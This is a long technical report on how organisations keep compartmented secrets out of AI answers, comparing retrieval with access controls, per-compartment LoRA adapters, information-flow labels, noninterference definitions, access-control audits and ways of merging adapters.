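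On Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, deleting the copies lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points, to 32.4%. Guessing would score about 25%, because the test is multiple-choice with four options. The score on a test of general knowledge changed by less than 3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised the biology score to 42.8%. For the best unlearning method that Jin and colleagues used as a comparison, the biology score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

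REX could help a laboratory that discovers its method notes are already in the base model. But some of the knowledge stays in the original experts and in parts of the model that relocation never updates, so the laboratory couldn't guarantee that the method was gone. Each new batch of secrets would also require another relocation. GRAM and REX are better suited to knowledge that changes slowly, such as virology or an agency's closed case files, than to the notes of an ongoing project.

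## Keeping secrets in documents instead of weights

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps fast-changing notes in a searchable document collection instead of training the model on them. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the model's input alongside the question, so the model can use a memo filed that morning to answer a question in the afternoon.

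### The case for retrieval

No jailbreak can extract a secret that is in neither the model's weights nor its input. The search program selects what goes into the input, and it can do so based on who the user is. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a design in which the component that checks permissions never reads the request, so clever wording can't influence it.

When secrets stay in documents, the organisation's file permissions already set the access rules. Nobody has to train an adapter for each compartment, and a user with three clearances can get passages from all three in one answer. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, assume that the model may leak anything it receives, so they apply all the protection before anything reaches it. One shared model can then serve every group of users.

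Withdrawing a document means deleting it from the library's index so that later searches cannot find it. Retrieval also makes it easier to trace where an answer came from. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that such tracing is difficult when the knowledge is in the weights. A retrieval system can record which passages it supplied, so an agency can carry their classification markings over to the answer.

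Former intelligence officers make a similar case in German's article. If every analyst's assistant had learned all the agency's secrets, Raymond says, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond's company, Unstructured, converts agencies' files into a form that these systems can search, so Raymond has a commercial interest in the argument. But agencies already use this approach. German reports that 14,000 teams in 27 American government agencies subscribe to Ask Sage, a platform that answers questions from their restricted documents.

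OpenAI also uses retrieval internally. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant that searches the company's Slack messages, documents and data tables. Employees can use it to query only the tables they already have permission to use. OpenAI could train a model on this material more easily than almost any other company, so its choice of retrieval is some evidence that the approach works well for company knowledge.

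### One query, from login to deletion

In German's example, an Iraq analyst asks for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. The answer is in recent classified reports, which the analyst is allowed to read.

Before the analyst logs in, a program splits each report into passages, converts them into vectors and stores the vectors in an index. It must also copy each report's permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) explains how to do this for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product. SharePoint files can inherit permissions from their folders, so the program works out the final list of readers for each file and stores it with the passages. It identifies readers by permanent ID numbers because names and email addresses can change.

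Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes how a commercial search service checks permissions when the analyst asks a question. The analyst's login produces a token, which the application sends with the question. The service looks up the analyst's groups and builds a filter that lets a passage through if its access list includes the analyst or one of those groups. If the permission check fails for technical reasons, the service returns an error instead of partly filtered results.

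The search then ranks the permitted passages by how closely they match the question. The system gives the best few to a commercial model on a secure server, and the model writes the answer. If the analyst asks about covert sources in China, the search finds nothing because the analyst's library has no such reports, and the model can't recall them because it never trained on them. When the session ends, the system can delete the question, the passages and the answer.

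The permission check has to be a separate step because search engines rank by relevance. Arceo and Narsing express the rule as a pair of conditions. A document d may reach the model for user u and query q only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where θ is a minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. Without the second condition, searches in their tests returned another group's data in 98% to 100% of attempts.

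When the system applies the policy also matters. Suppose a library has 10,000 passages and the analyst may read 500 of them. If the system picks the best five from the whole library and then removes the forbidden ones, it may have nothing left, even though the analyst's 500 include a good answer. Arceo and Narsing consider this order secure as long as forbidden passages are removed before the model receives its input, but warn that it misses relevant passages in large libraries. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, is more critical. It cites a study in which checking permissions after the search exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. In another study, the database applied the policy itself, and none of 1,000 queries leaked forbidden text.

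### Wrong permissions, shared caches and lasting memories

All of this depends on correct permissions. A file accidentally shared with the whole company might go unnoticed for years, until an assistant starts quoting it. Technical limits can cause errors too. Microsoft warns that its search service may not enforce permission entries beyond the first 32 for a file in one kind of storage, or the first 1,000 for a SharePoint file. Some early preview versions returned every document if the application did not send the user's token. Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

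Copied permissions also go out of date. If an administrator removes someone's access to a SharePoint file, that person may still get its contents from the assistant until the program next updates the index. Microsoft reports that one customer with highly sensitive documents accepted a limited delay. For the removal to take effect at the next query, the operator has to update the index immediately or check the original permissions on every query.

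A single index for all compartments is an attractive target because an intruder who copies it gets everything. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two alternatives to labelling passages in a shared index. Operators can build a separate index for each access policy, or transform the vectors so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. For the invented laboratory's four projects, separate indexes seem simplest because each can have its own encryption key.

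Caches are harder to separate without losing speed. A model server often caches the processed form of recent text to avoid processing it again. If users share that cache, someone who guesses the opening of a document might learn from an unusually fast reply that a colleague has just used it. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing and cache attacks from their guarantee. German adds that a commercial service may also keep documents in a temporary cache that the provider can see.

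Information saved in an agent's memory can lose the access restrictions it had in its original source. OpenAI's data agent saves corrections and other useful findings, either for one user or for everyone. Suppose the laboratory's training engineer corrects a similar agent about the secret recipe and saves the correction for everyone. The data researcher could then receive it without opening a restricted file. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested giving each memory its own list of permitted readers. Without the lists, forbidden items entered 82% of 100,000 model inputs. When the system checked the lists before ranking the memories, no forbidden items got in, and users received more of the relevant items they were allowed to see.

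Even perfect permissions don't prevent a model from inferring restricted facts. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model can work one out by combining harmless passages from several documents. Officials already classify some compilations for this reason, and a good assistant makes compiling much easier.

### The case for training

Tiwari and colleagues argue that organisations will need both retrieval and training. They accept that retrieval is better for adding recent information and tracing its source. But every retrieved passage lengthens the model's input and makes the answer more expensive, which limits how much new information the model can use at once. They expect training to work better for learning from large datasets, combining knowledge from several fields, and picking up a writing style or specialist vocabulary.

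Suppose the training engineer asks which kinds of recipe change have tended to make training unstable. The evidence may be spread over 300 experiment reports, none of which states the pattern. A search that returns the five most relevant passages would miss most of that evidence. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that splitting documents into passages breaks up the evidence, and that models sometimes overlook or misread relevant parts of a long input.

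### Retrieval and fine-tuning compared

Three comparisons provide quantitative evidence on the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) tested three older 7-billion-parameter models with four-option multiple-choice questions about events that happened after the models' pretraining. *Wnuan* (Shi, Qiu et al., 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on the internal documents of a Beijing heating company. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on stories, medical documents and financial reports.

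| Test | Neither | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events of 2024 (Yang and colleagues), average of three models | 29% | 69% | 35% on raw text, 84% on questions | – |
| Heating company (Shi, Qiu and colleagues), including partly correct answers | 53% | 73% | 92% | 82% |
| Stories, medicine and finance (Han and colleagues), average of six results | – | 64% | 66% | 70% |

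Yang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, so their results are directly relevant to designs with one adapter per compartment. An adapter trained on the raw text barely helped. Training on questions and answers did much better than retrieval, but part of that gain may have come from learning to recognise what a correct option looks like.

The heating company's results are the most favourable to training. Shi, Qiu and colleagues turned its documents into about 221,000 question-and-answer pairs, trained the model on them, and then trained it further on questions it still got wrong. The training and test questions came from the same documents, and 458 of the 707 test questions were very similar to a training question. The results are therefore a better guide to how an internal assistant would handle predictable questions than unexpected ones. Many of the answers can't have been very secret,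 since GPT-5.4 answered 68% of the questions acceptably without seeing any company documents.

Adding retrieval to the trained heating model made it worse, especially when the search returned passages from the wrong part of the business. The system always inserted five passages, whether or not they were useful. Training also lowered the average score on three general tests by about five points, mostly because the model became worse at following instructions. In a separate test, a LoRA adapter on a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, raised its score from 60% to 81%, so the benefit doesn't require retraining every weight.

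Han and colleagues used a stronger retrieval system, which found 128 passages and then chose the best eight. Training beat retrieval in five of six cases, but only by a small margin on average, and using both worked best. Before training, they had another model write questions and rewrite the documents in many ways. On the stories, they estimated that a model with 14 billion parameters would need 102 times as much generated text as original text to match retrieval, and one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times as much. They estimated that their largest run would take 18.5 hours on a single H100 chip at its theoretical top speed, which most organisations could afford. But the generated text paraphrases the secrets, so a laboratory would have to protect it as carefully as the originals.

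Training has less of an advantage over retrieval when the search almost always finds the right passage. In one such test in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), training on generated text raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Retrieval improved accuracy more, but training achieved over 80% of that improvement.

### Longer inputs and repeated searches

Tiwari and colleagues' point about length is weaker now than when they made it. GPT-2, one of the models they tested, could read 1,024 tokens at a time, while leading models can now read about a million. The stories in Han and colleagues' test come to about 1.6 million tokens, so more than half of them would fit into one input. The financial reports come to about 22 million tokens and still need a search. Computation also remains a problem, because the server has to process a long input again for each question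 unless it keeps a cache, which needs its own access rules.

Agents weaken the objection about scattered evidence. OpenAI's data agent examines its intermediate results and tries another approach if something looks wrong. A similar agent could read all 300 experiment reports in batches and note the findings on instability in each. It would take longer than a model that had learned the pattern in training, but it could cite the reports.

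None of the comparisons above tested repeated searches or today's strongest models, so they probably understate what retrieval can do. They don't settle the question of style and vocabulary, because they measured only whether answers were correct.

### Where training still has an advantage

Training has its largest measured advantage on routine questions about a stable collection of documents, as at the heating company. Manuals and operating procedures change slowly, and an organisation can generate practice questions from them in advance. Training also has a small advantage on questions about long stories and medical documents.

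The evidence is mixed on whether training or retrieval handles exact figures better. On the financial reports, training scored about five points higher than retrieval with one of Han and colleagues' models and about three points lower with the other. The heating model's remaining mistakes often involved exact numbers and dates, which a retrieved passage would state directly. Whether training or retrieval works better for code remains open, because Tiwari and colleagues did not compare their experts with retrieval.

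The hypothetical laboratory could therefore keep its current recipe and latest results in a library with access controls, and train an adapter for each project on settled material such as the project's methods and terminology. It could use the same list of clearances to control which adapters run and which documents the search can open.

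## What the separation guarantees and how it is tested

Adapter systems and document libraries are both meant to ensure that a user's answers contain nothing from compartments closed to that user. This guarantee can be defined in several ways, and a system can meet one definition but not another. Computer scientists worked out the main definitions in the 1970s and 1980s for military computers shared by people with different clearances.

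### No read up, no write down

Bell and LaPadula began the best-known model of such a machine in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). The finished model has two main rules. A program may not read a file unless its user's clearance covers the file's label, and a program that is reading one file may not write to another file with a lower label. Security engineers call these rules "no read up" and "no write down".

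The rule about writing exists because a cleared person's software can leak secrets. The invented laboratory's training engineer is allowed to open the secret recipe, but a faulty or malicious program running under the engineer's login could copy it into a folder that the data researcher can read. A file server that checks only who reads what would allow this. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) explains why the two rules stop it. If information can move from a file to a program only when the program's label is at least as high as the file's, and from the program to another file only when that file's label is at least as high as the program's, it can never reach a file with a lower label than the one it came from.

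The adapter designs described so far mostly enforce the rule about reading. They control which parameters can contribute to an answer, but not where the user or agent puts the answer.

### The label of a combined answer

Denning arranges labels in a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a lowest label that is at least as high as both. Classification levels alone form a simple line. With compartments, a label consists of a level ℓ and a set of compartments K, and information may flow to another label only if that label has at least the same level and includes all the same compartments. When a program combines two inputs, the output gets

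(ℓ₁, K₁) ⊕ (ℓ₂, K₂) = (max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), K₁ ∪ K₂)

The laboratory's four projects have 16 possible labels, from the empty set to all four. An answer drawn from the data and method projects gets the label {data, method}, so the training engineer and the research director may read it, but the data researcher may not. Only the director may read an answer drawn from data and chips. If the laboratory also used levels, with the data notes at Secret and the recipe at Top Secret, the {data, method} answer would be Top Secret. An engineer with access to both compartments but only a Secret clearance could not read it.

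An output's label depends on which inputs were used to produce it, regardless of how much the output reveals about them. In Denning's example, a program adds a and b. The result equals a when b is zero, so it always needs a label at least as high as a's. By the same reasoning, if the model used a recipe to produce the word "yes", that word gets the same label as a printout of the whole recipe. If one model were fine-tuned on all four projects, every answer's label would include all four compartments, and only the director could read the answers. Separate adapters allow lower labels because the server can base each answer's label on the adapters that ran.

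Even so, the list of adapters that ran can be too short. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, where a program copies information, from implicit ones, where information affects what the program does. For example, if a program runs the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0", someone who knows that b started at 1 can learn whether a was 0 by checking b afterwards, even if the program never changed b.

Choosing an adapter is also an implicit flow. Suppose the research director asks a question, and the gate compares it with all four projects and runs only the data adapter. That choice depends partly on what the other three projects contain, so the strict label covers all four, and the director is not allowed to forward the answer to the data researcher. The director can avoid this by limiting the session to the data project before asking.

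### Noninterference for a trained model

Tiwari and colleagues adapt the idea of noninterference from ordinary programs to models. Let D and D′ be two training sets divided into the same compartments, and let a be the set of compartments a user may access. If D and D′ are identical in every compartment in a, then for every query x the definition requires

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

where M_D(a, x) is the probability distribution over all the answers that the model trained on D could give.

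If a second laboratory had the same data notes but cookery recipes in place of the method notes, the data researcher would have to get the same distribution of answers in both laboratories. The definition compares distributions because language models choose words partly at random, so two different answers to one question don't prove a violation. It also covers where an answer stops, so a secret can't make answers longer. It does not cover how long the server takes to reply. Denning's model likewise leaves out "covert" channels, such as a program's effect on the machine's load.

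Adapters can meet this definition. The data adapter depends only on the data notes, and a gate such as gate-pairwise compares the query only with permitted compartments. Replacing the method notes doesn't change the data adapter, the gate, or the frozen base model, so it can't change the answers.

The argument assumes that the files are in the right compartments and that the base model contains no secrets. A recipe misfiled among the data notes counts as data in both D and D′, so the data adapter can reproduce it without violating noninterference.

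### How a permitted choice can leak

A gate trained on all the data breaks noninterference in the earlier example, where the training engineer types a sentence about Heron, the chip project's code name. Suppose the gate has learned from the chip files to give the data adapter 70% of the weight and the method adapter 30% whenever a query mentions Heron. If the chip files had never used the name, the gate would have given them 50% each, as it does for any unfamiliar word.

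Suppose the data adapter continues the sentence with "cooling" with probability 0.10, and the method adapter with probability 0.30. With the real chip files, the assistant writes "cooling" with probability 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. With chip files that never mention Heron, the probability is 0.20. The engineer is allowed to use both adapters, and neither has changed, but the output depends on a compartment the engineer can't access.

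An engineer who can see the model's probabilities would notice the difference by comparing with a made-up name. An engineer who sees only text could use a short script to collect the answers, and would need about 2,000 for each name to tell a probability of 0.16 from 0.20 with a 5% risk of error in either direction.

Tiwari and colleagues also propose a weaker standard, ε-noninterference, which lets forbidden data change the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. They hope that allowing a little leakage would improve answers to questions outside the user's own compartments, but leave the methods to future work. In the Heron example the ratio is 0.8, so ε would have to be at least 0.22. This allowance can add up over repeated queries. After 100 independent answers the limit could reach ε = 22, a factor of more than three billion. The weaker standard therefore needs a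 cap on queries as well as a small ε, and it suits a marketing plan better than a secret that fits in one equation.

### What a relevant response proves

Jayaraman and colleagues base their definition on parameters instead of outputs. A compartment "affects" a parameter if training on the compartment's data changed that parameter. A response is relevant to a user's compartments if the model generated it using only parameters those compartments affect and parameters that belong to no compartment, such as the frozen base. The system enforces access control correctly if every response is relevant to the compartments of the user who receives it.

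The proof that their designs do this is short. Each compartment's data changes only that compartment's adapters, and the server runs the adapters that match the user's compartments, so the response comes from the permitted parameters. The proof assumes that the login system identifies the user's compartments correctly and that nobody can tamper with the list. Read literally, the definition requires the use of the permitted parameters but doesn't rule out others. Jayaraman and colleagues state separately that no adapter trained on forbidden data contributes.

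So the proof establishes only which parameters the model used, not what the answer reveals. A response that contains a misfiled recipe still counts as relevant under the definition, and so does one in which the base model works out the recipe from published papers. It is also unclear how the definition applies to a gate trained on pooled data, which is neither one compartment's adapter nor independent of all of them. The paper's designs avoid this problem because they have no trained gate.

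The definition also extends to retrieval, where a response is relevant if the retrieved passages came from the user's compartments. The same limits apply.

### The audit game

A proof about an algorithm doesn't show that a particular server runs it correctly. An administrator may have entered the wrong adapter in the table, or a programmer may have left an old one loaded. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore describe an audit as a game between an auditor and the system.

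The auditor logs in as one user and asks a question drawn from that user's compartments, then asks the same question while logged in as a second user who shares no compartments with the first. Each response gets a score between 0 and 1 for how much it reflects the first user's data. If the scores differ by at least a chosen threshold, the auditor concludes that the access control works.

The two users must not share a compartment, because a shared one would shrink the difference even in a sound system. Only two of the six pairs among the laboratory's four people qualify: the hardware designer with either the data researcher or the training engineer. The auditor can avoid this limit by emulating users with any combination of compartments, but this requires privileges that no ordinary user should have.

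The Utility Gap Index is the average absolute difference in quality between answers given with the right adapter and answers given with another compartment's adapter. On SimpleQA, gaps reached 0.5 with measures that reward exact wording. Measures of similar meaning gave smaller gaps, since a wrong answer can still resemble the right one. Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 in word-for-word accuracy sufficient evidence that the control works.

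The size of the measured gap depends on which questions are used. On SimpleQA, the separate Llama adapters answered 55% of their training questions word for word, but only 2% of questions they had not trained on, so only training questions can produce a gap near 0.5. An auditor who wrote new questions on the same subjects would find almost no gap and might wrongly report a failure.

The Domain Distinguishability Index instead uses membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data. The auditor activates one compartment's adapter, then takes texts from that compartment's training data and texts from another compartment. Each text gets a score for how strongly the model's output suggests it was trained on that text. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the active compartment scores higher than one from the other, averaged over all pairs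 of compartments. An index of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Jayaraman and colleagues used five scoring methods, and the table gives the range of results for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison system was a single adapter trained on all the data, with a prefix such as "use domain 1" before each query.

| Dataset | Separate adapters | One adapter, rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (questions about weapons and hacking) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.52–0.55 |
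| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.54–0.57 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.50–0.53 |
| RCV1 (news stories) | 0.93–1.00 | 0.50 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical papers) | 0.77–1.00 | 0.50 |

The prompt rule failed because the prefixes differed by only a word or two, and the model tended to ignore them. A more detailed instruction might have done better, but Jayaraman and colleagues did not test one.

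The researchers prefer this index to the utility gap, and the PubMedQA results show why. The utility gap there was close to zero because the compartments were so alike, but the best of the five attacks still scored 1.00 on the index. That attack compares the model's prediction error on each text with the bare base model's error, so a text that is easy for any model gets no advantage. The other four attacks scored between 0.77 and 0.90, which supports the researchers' warning that the index is only as good as the best available attack.

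An auditor who tests only one pair of compartments in one direction could mistake an easy subject for working access control. In the prompt results, one of the methods averaged 0.50 on SimpleQA, with a standard deviation of 0.43 across pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread that wide means many pairs scored close to 0 or close to 1. The likely reason is that some subjects are easier to predict than others whatever the prompt. If sports questions always look more familiar than art questions, the pair scores high in one direction and low in the other, and the average is near 0.50. With separate adapters, the same method averaged 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the scores were high in both directions.

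### One score, two readings

*PermDoRA* applies the same index to a similar design but interprets it in the opposite way. It trains an adapter for each subject with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of an update separately. On three SimpleQA subjects, the index averaged 0.65. Jayaraman and colleagues would consider that disappointingly low, but *PermDoRA* concludes that the design gives no strong guarantee of privacy, because anything above 0.5 means that an observer can partly tell which texts belong to the active adapter.

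They disagree because they test different things. Jayaraman and colleagues test whether the server switched on the right adapter, and a high score is good because an adapter should recognise its own training texts. *PermDoRA* tests whether someone who can query an adapter can find out what it was trained on, which makes a high score bad. Such a leak can matter even among cleared users, for example if a hospital's staff may consult a medical adapter but should not learn whose records went into it. It hardly matters for the laboratory's data researcher, who may open all the data team's files anyway.

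Neither reading tells the laboratory whether the data researcher can learn anything about the method project. Suppose that, on some scale of familiarity, the data team's files score 10 in the researcher's session and the method team's files score 4. The index is a perfect 1.0. But if the method files would have scored 2 in a system that had never seen them, something has leaked, and the index can't show it. The auditor needs a different comparison for each purpose:

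| What the auditor wants to know about the data researcher's session | Texts to compare | Desired score |
|---|---|---|
| Is the data adapter running? | Data files used in training, and files from another project | Near 1 |
| Does the data adapter reveal which data files trained it? | Data files used in training, and similar ones held back | Near 0.5 if this is secret |
| Has the method project leaked into the session? | Method files used in training, and similar ones held back | 0.5 |

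The last row matters most for compartments. An operator can also test noninterference more directly by replacing the method adapter with random numbers and replaying the data researcher's queries. The model's probabilities should be identical before and after. The server should be otherwise idle, because processing several users' queries together can slightly change the rounding. The test would catch a wrong table entry or an adapter left loaded, but not a misfiled document or a gate already trained on the method files.

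*PermDoRA*'s lower score probably reflects lighter training, since an adapter that has memorised less is harder to recognise. Its adapters had a quarter of the rank of Jayaraman and colleagues', were trained at a lower learning rate, and answered about 12% of questions correctly. The two utility gaps also aren't comparable, because they use different baselines. *PermDoRA* reports a gap of 0.12 relative to a model without the subject's adapter, which answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly, while Jayaraman and colleagues compare with another compartment's adapter. *PermDoRA*'s baseline is closer to what an uncleared user could get.

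### Labels for agents

An agent may put an answer into a report, a message or a web search, so it also needs the rule against "writing down", or moving information to a less restricted place. Microsoft's FIDES, for example, applies information-flow labels to agents' outputs and tool calls.

The mechanism resembles one Denning describes in several early systems, where a program's label rises with everything it reads and never falls. Suppose one of the laboratory's research agents starts with an empty label. Its label becomes {data} when it reads the data team's notes, then {data, method} when it gets an answer from the method adapter. If it tries to post a summary in the data team's channel, the server blocks the post because the channel's label lacks the method project. A public web search has an empty label, so the server would have blocked one as soon as the agent read its first secret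 file. This prevents the leaks through search queries that separate adapters can't, without relying on the agent's judgement.

Implicit flows are harder to handle in an agent than in an ordinary program. One early design raised a program's label when it entered a branch that depended on a secret, and restored the old label when it left. With a language model, there is no point at which the old label can safely be restored, because anything in the model's input may influence every later word. If the agent posts "run finished" only when the secret recipe works, its colleagues also learn something when it posts nothing. A cautious operator therefore has to treat everything the agent does as carrying its full label.

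Labels therefore tend to grow until hardly anyone can read anything. Suppose a report starts with the label {data}, and each revision has a 10% chance of drawing on each of the other three projects. After 20 revisions, the chance that it has drawn on none of them is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 1 in 550. The data researcher could read almost none of these reports, even though many would retain nothing sensitive from the other projects. The operator can slow this down by giving each task to a new agent with an empty label and only the files it needs.

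Someone eventually has to lower a label, and the two rules don't determine who may do it. McLean (1987) illustrated the problem with an imaginary "system Z", which responds to any request for a file by lowering every label to the lowest level and then granting access. No one reads above their clearance, so system Z satisfies Bell and LaPadula's definition of a secure system, but it protects nothing. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids changing the label of a file in use. McLean answered that the model contains no such principle, and that one that never allowed such changes would be "too confining". The security of a labelled system therefore depends heavily on the people allowed to change labels. In RAND's example of the data mix, that was the cleared researcher who wrote the summary.

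### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The Pentagon is starting to hand some classification decisions to AI. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, issued a memo on 5 October giving the department six months to begin a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

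The existing classification process is poor. An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of officials using outdated software, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. According to the memo, wrong labels trap useful information in separate "stovepipes". A reliable automatic classifier could also help with the laboratory's problem of rising labels by checking whether a report still contains anything from the method project.

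But a classifier that is right 99% of the time would still mislabel 1.4 million pages of that backlog. Labels that are too high withhold information unnecessarily, while a label that is too low can let a secret into the training data for a model that everyone uses. No later check would catch that error, because noninterference and the audit game both assume the labels are correct. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling, but that AI might also make such mistakes faster. Wallin also warned that an adversary could piece together a secret from individually harmless items. A classifier that judges one document at a time would miss that, even if it labelled every document correctly.

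## Users and agents with several clearances

The invented laboratory's training engineer is cleared for data and method, and often asks questions that involve both. If the laboratory has trained one adapter per project, the server has to answer from two sets of parameters that nobody trained to work together.

Four projects allow 15 non-empty sets of clearances, of which four cover a single project and 11 cover several (six pairs, four triples and the full set). With n compartments there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets, but few organisations would come close, because the number of sets in use can't exceed the number of users. Jayaraman and colleagues also expect the number in use to be much smaller than the limit. The laboratory's four people hold four different sets, three of which cover more than one project. Agents could raise the number of sets in use, since an operator may give each task its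 own set.

### Four ways to combine compartments

The server can run all the permitted adapters and average what they add. With k adapters, each adapted layer then outputs

W₀x + (1/k) Σᵢ BᵢAᵢx

This needs no preparation. The cost comes with every query, as k small extra multiplications per layer. *AC-LoRA* does the same with unequal weights.

An operator can instead merge the weights in advance by computing

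ΔW = (1/k) Σᵢ BᵢAᵢ

for each set of clearances in use. This involves no training, and afterwards a query costs no more than it would with one adapter. The plain average gives exactly the same layer output as the first formula, because multiplying x by a sum is the same as adding up the products. So merging can only do better or worse than averaging activations if it does something more. The sum of k updates of rank r can have a rank as high as kr, and many operators compress it back to rank r with singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps the strongest directions and drops the rest. Jayaraman and colleagues chose a method called KnOTS, which uses SVD to align the adapters in a shared space before merging them, as *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (2026) explains.

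A programmer can easily get merging wrong by averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately. For two adapters that gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms pair one project's B with the other project's A, a combination that training never produced. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works through this error in an appendix and merges the full updates instead. Adapters that share one A matrix, as in *SEQR*, don't have this problem.

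Tiwari and colleagues combine output probabilities, which they call ensembling. The server runs the whole model once with each adapter and takes a weighted average:

p(next token) = Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(next token), with wⱼ = pⱼ(text so far) / Σᵢ pᵢ(text so far)

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives with adapter j loaded, so adapters that predicted the preceding text better get more weight. Every token requires k full runs of the model. The weights can also become very uneven. If one adapter gives each token a probability 10% higher than another does, then after 100 tokens it has almost 14,000 times the weight, and the ensemble is practically a single adapter. That is fine for a document that belongs to one compartment, but it doesn't help much with a question that needs knowledge from two.

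The last option is a union adapter, which the operator trains on the combined data of all the compartments in a set S:

B_S A_S = train(∪ dᵢ for i in S)

Nearly all the work is done before the first query, and it must be repeated whenever the data changes. Each of the laboratory's four projects belongs to eight of the 15 possible sets, so training an adapter for every set would take eight times as much work as training one adapter per project. Training adapters only for the four sets that people hold takes 2.25 times as much, because the data notes go into three adapters and the other projects' notes into two each. Union training is therefore practical for a small organisation with stable teams, however many sets are possible in theory.

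None of the four methods lets in data from a forbidden compartment, as long as the operator sets any weights without using such data. The methods differ in how good their answers are.

### Two compartments, then more

Jayaraman and colleagues tested three of the methods on users with access to two compartments. The table gives the utility gap on Llama-3.1-8B, which is the difference in word-for-word accuracy between answers with the right adapters and answers with other compartments' adapters.

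| Dataset | Activations averaged | Weights merged | Union adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

With a single compartment, the gap on SimpleQA was about 0.50. Since the wrong adapter answers hardly any of these questions, the gap is roughly the share of training questions that the assistant can answer with the right one. For a user who gained a second clearance, the assistant would have gone from answering about half the questions to about a fifth, unless the operator trained a union adapter.

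With more compartments, merging quickly overtakes averaged activations. Both keep declining, while the union adapter holds its quality even beyond four compartments. Each configuration had only one training run, so the difference between 0.20 and 0.18 probably means nothing. Membership inference scores stayed high throughout, averaging between 0.85 and 0.98 on SimpleQA for all three methods, so the separation still worked and the only loss was in usefulness.

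Two older systems had the same problem. When Fleshman and colleagues used only the best-matching adapter on Mistral, perplexity was 1.9. It rose to 34.8 with the best two adapters and 43.0 with the best three, although the right adapter was nearly always among them. Without access to the right adapter, perplexity was 28.2, so a cleared user whose server averaged two adapters got worse results than an uncleared user. In these tests, only one adapter had been trained on each text, so adding others could only make the predictions worse.

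Tiwari and colleagues saw less harm from combining experts. On Reddit comments, ensembling reduced perplexity by up to 38%, and merging the experts' parameters reduced it by up to 29%. But much of that gain was in matching Reddit style, which averaging two experts does little to damage. They also found that extra experts helped mainly when the user lacked access to the text's own community or had access to few communities. When many experts were available, including the one for the text's community, that expert could do well alone.

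### Facts merge worse than skills

Adapters that teach a model different tasks survive merging fairly well. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (November 2026) found that merged adapters kept about 93% of the accuracy that each had on its own task, and that the choice of merging method made a difference of less than half a point. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects and weights up to 20 adapters for each input and reports that destructive interference is not a dominant effect. On this evidence alone, it would be reasonable to expect compartments to merge too.

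The newest test on factual knowledge is much less encouraging. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter for each document on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each question, they searched for the most relevant passages and merged the adapters for the documents containing them. The questions came from FinQA, which asks for calculations from companies' earnings reports, and TechQA, which asks for solutions from IBM's technical support notes. The model could answer few of them without the documents, so the test measured new knowledge.

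| Test | No documents | Best match's adapter alone | Three adapters merged | One adapter trained on all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 2.9 | 34.5 | 4.9 | 13.0 |
| TechQA | 21.1 | 57.4 | 23.5 | 40.0 |

Merging three adapters erased almost everything the model had learned through them. The researchers tried four merging rules, including TIES, which trims each update and resolves sign conflicts, and DARE, which drops random entries and rescales the rest. With five documents, all four rules scored within about a point of one another on each test. Larger adapters didn't help either. The researchers say they know of no competitive way to combine adapters trained on separate documents.

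The last column of the table also shows that union training can work poorly. One adapter for all 380 earnings reports scored 13.0, far below the 34.5 of the best match's own adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues' union adapters didn't have this problem, but on the tests where they did best, they held at most a few thousand short questions. The research director's union adapter has to hold four projects' notes, so it may need to be larger than the others or be split into several adapters with a gate.

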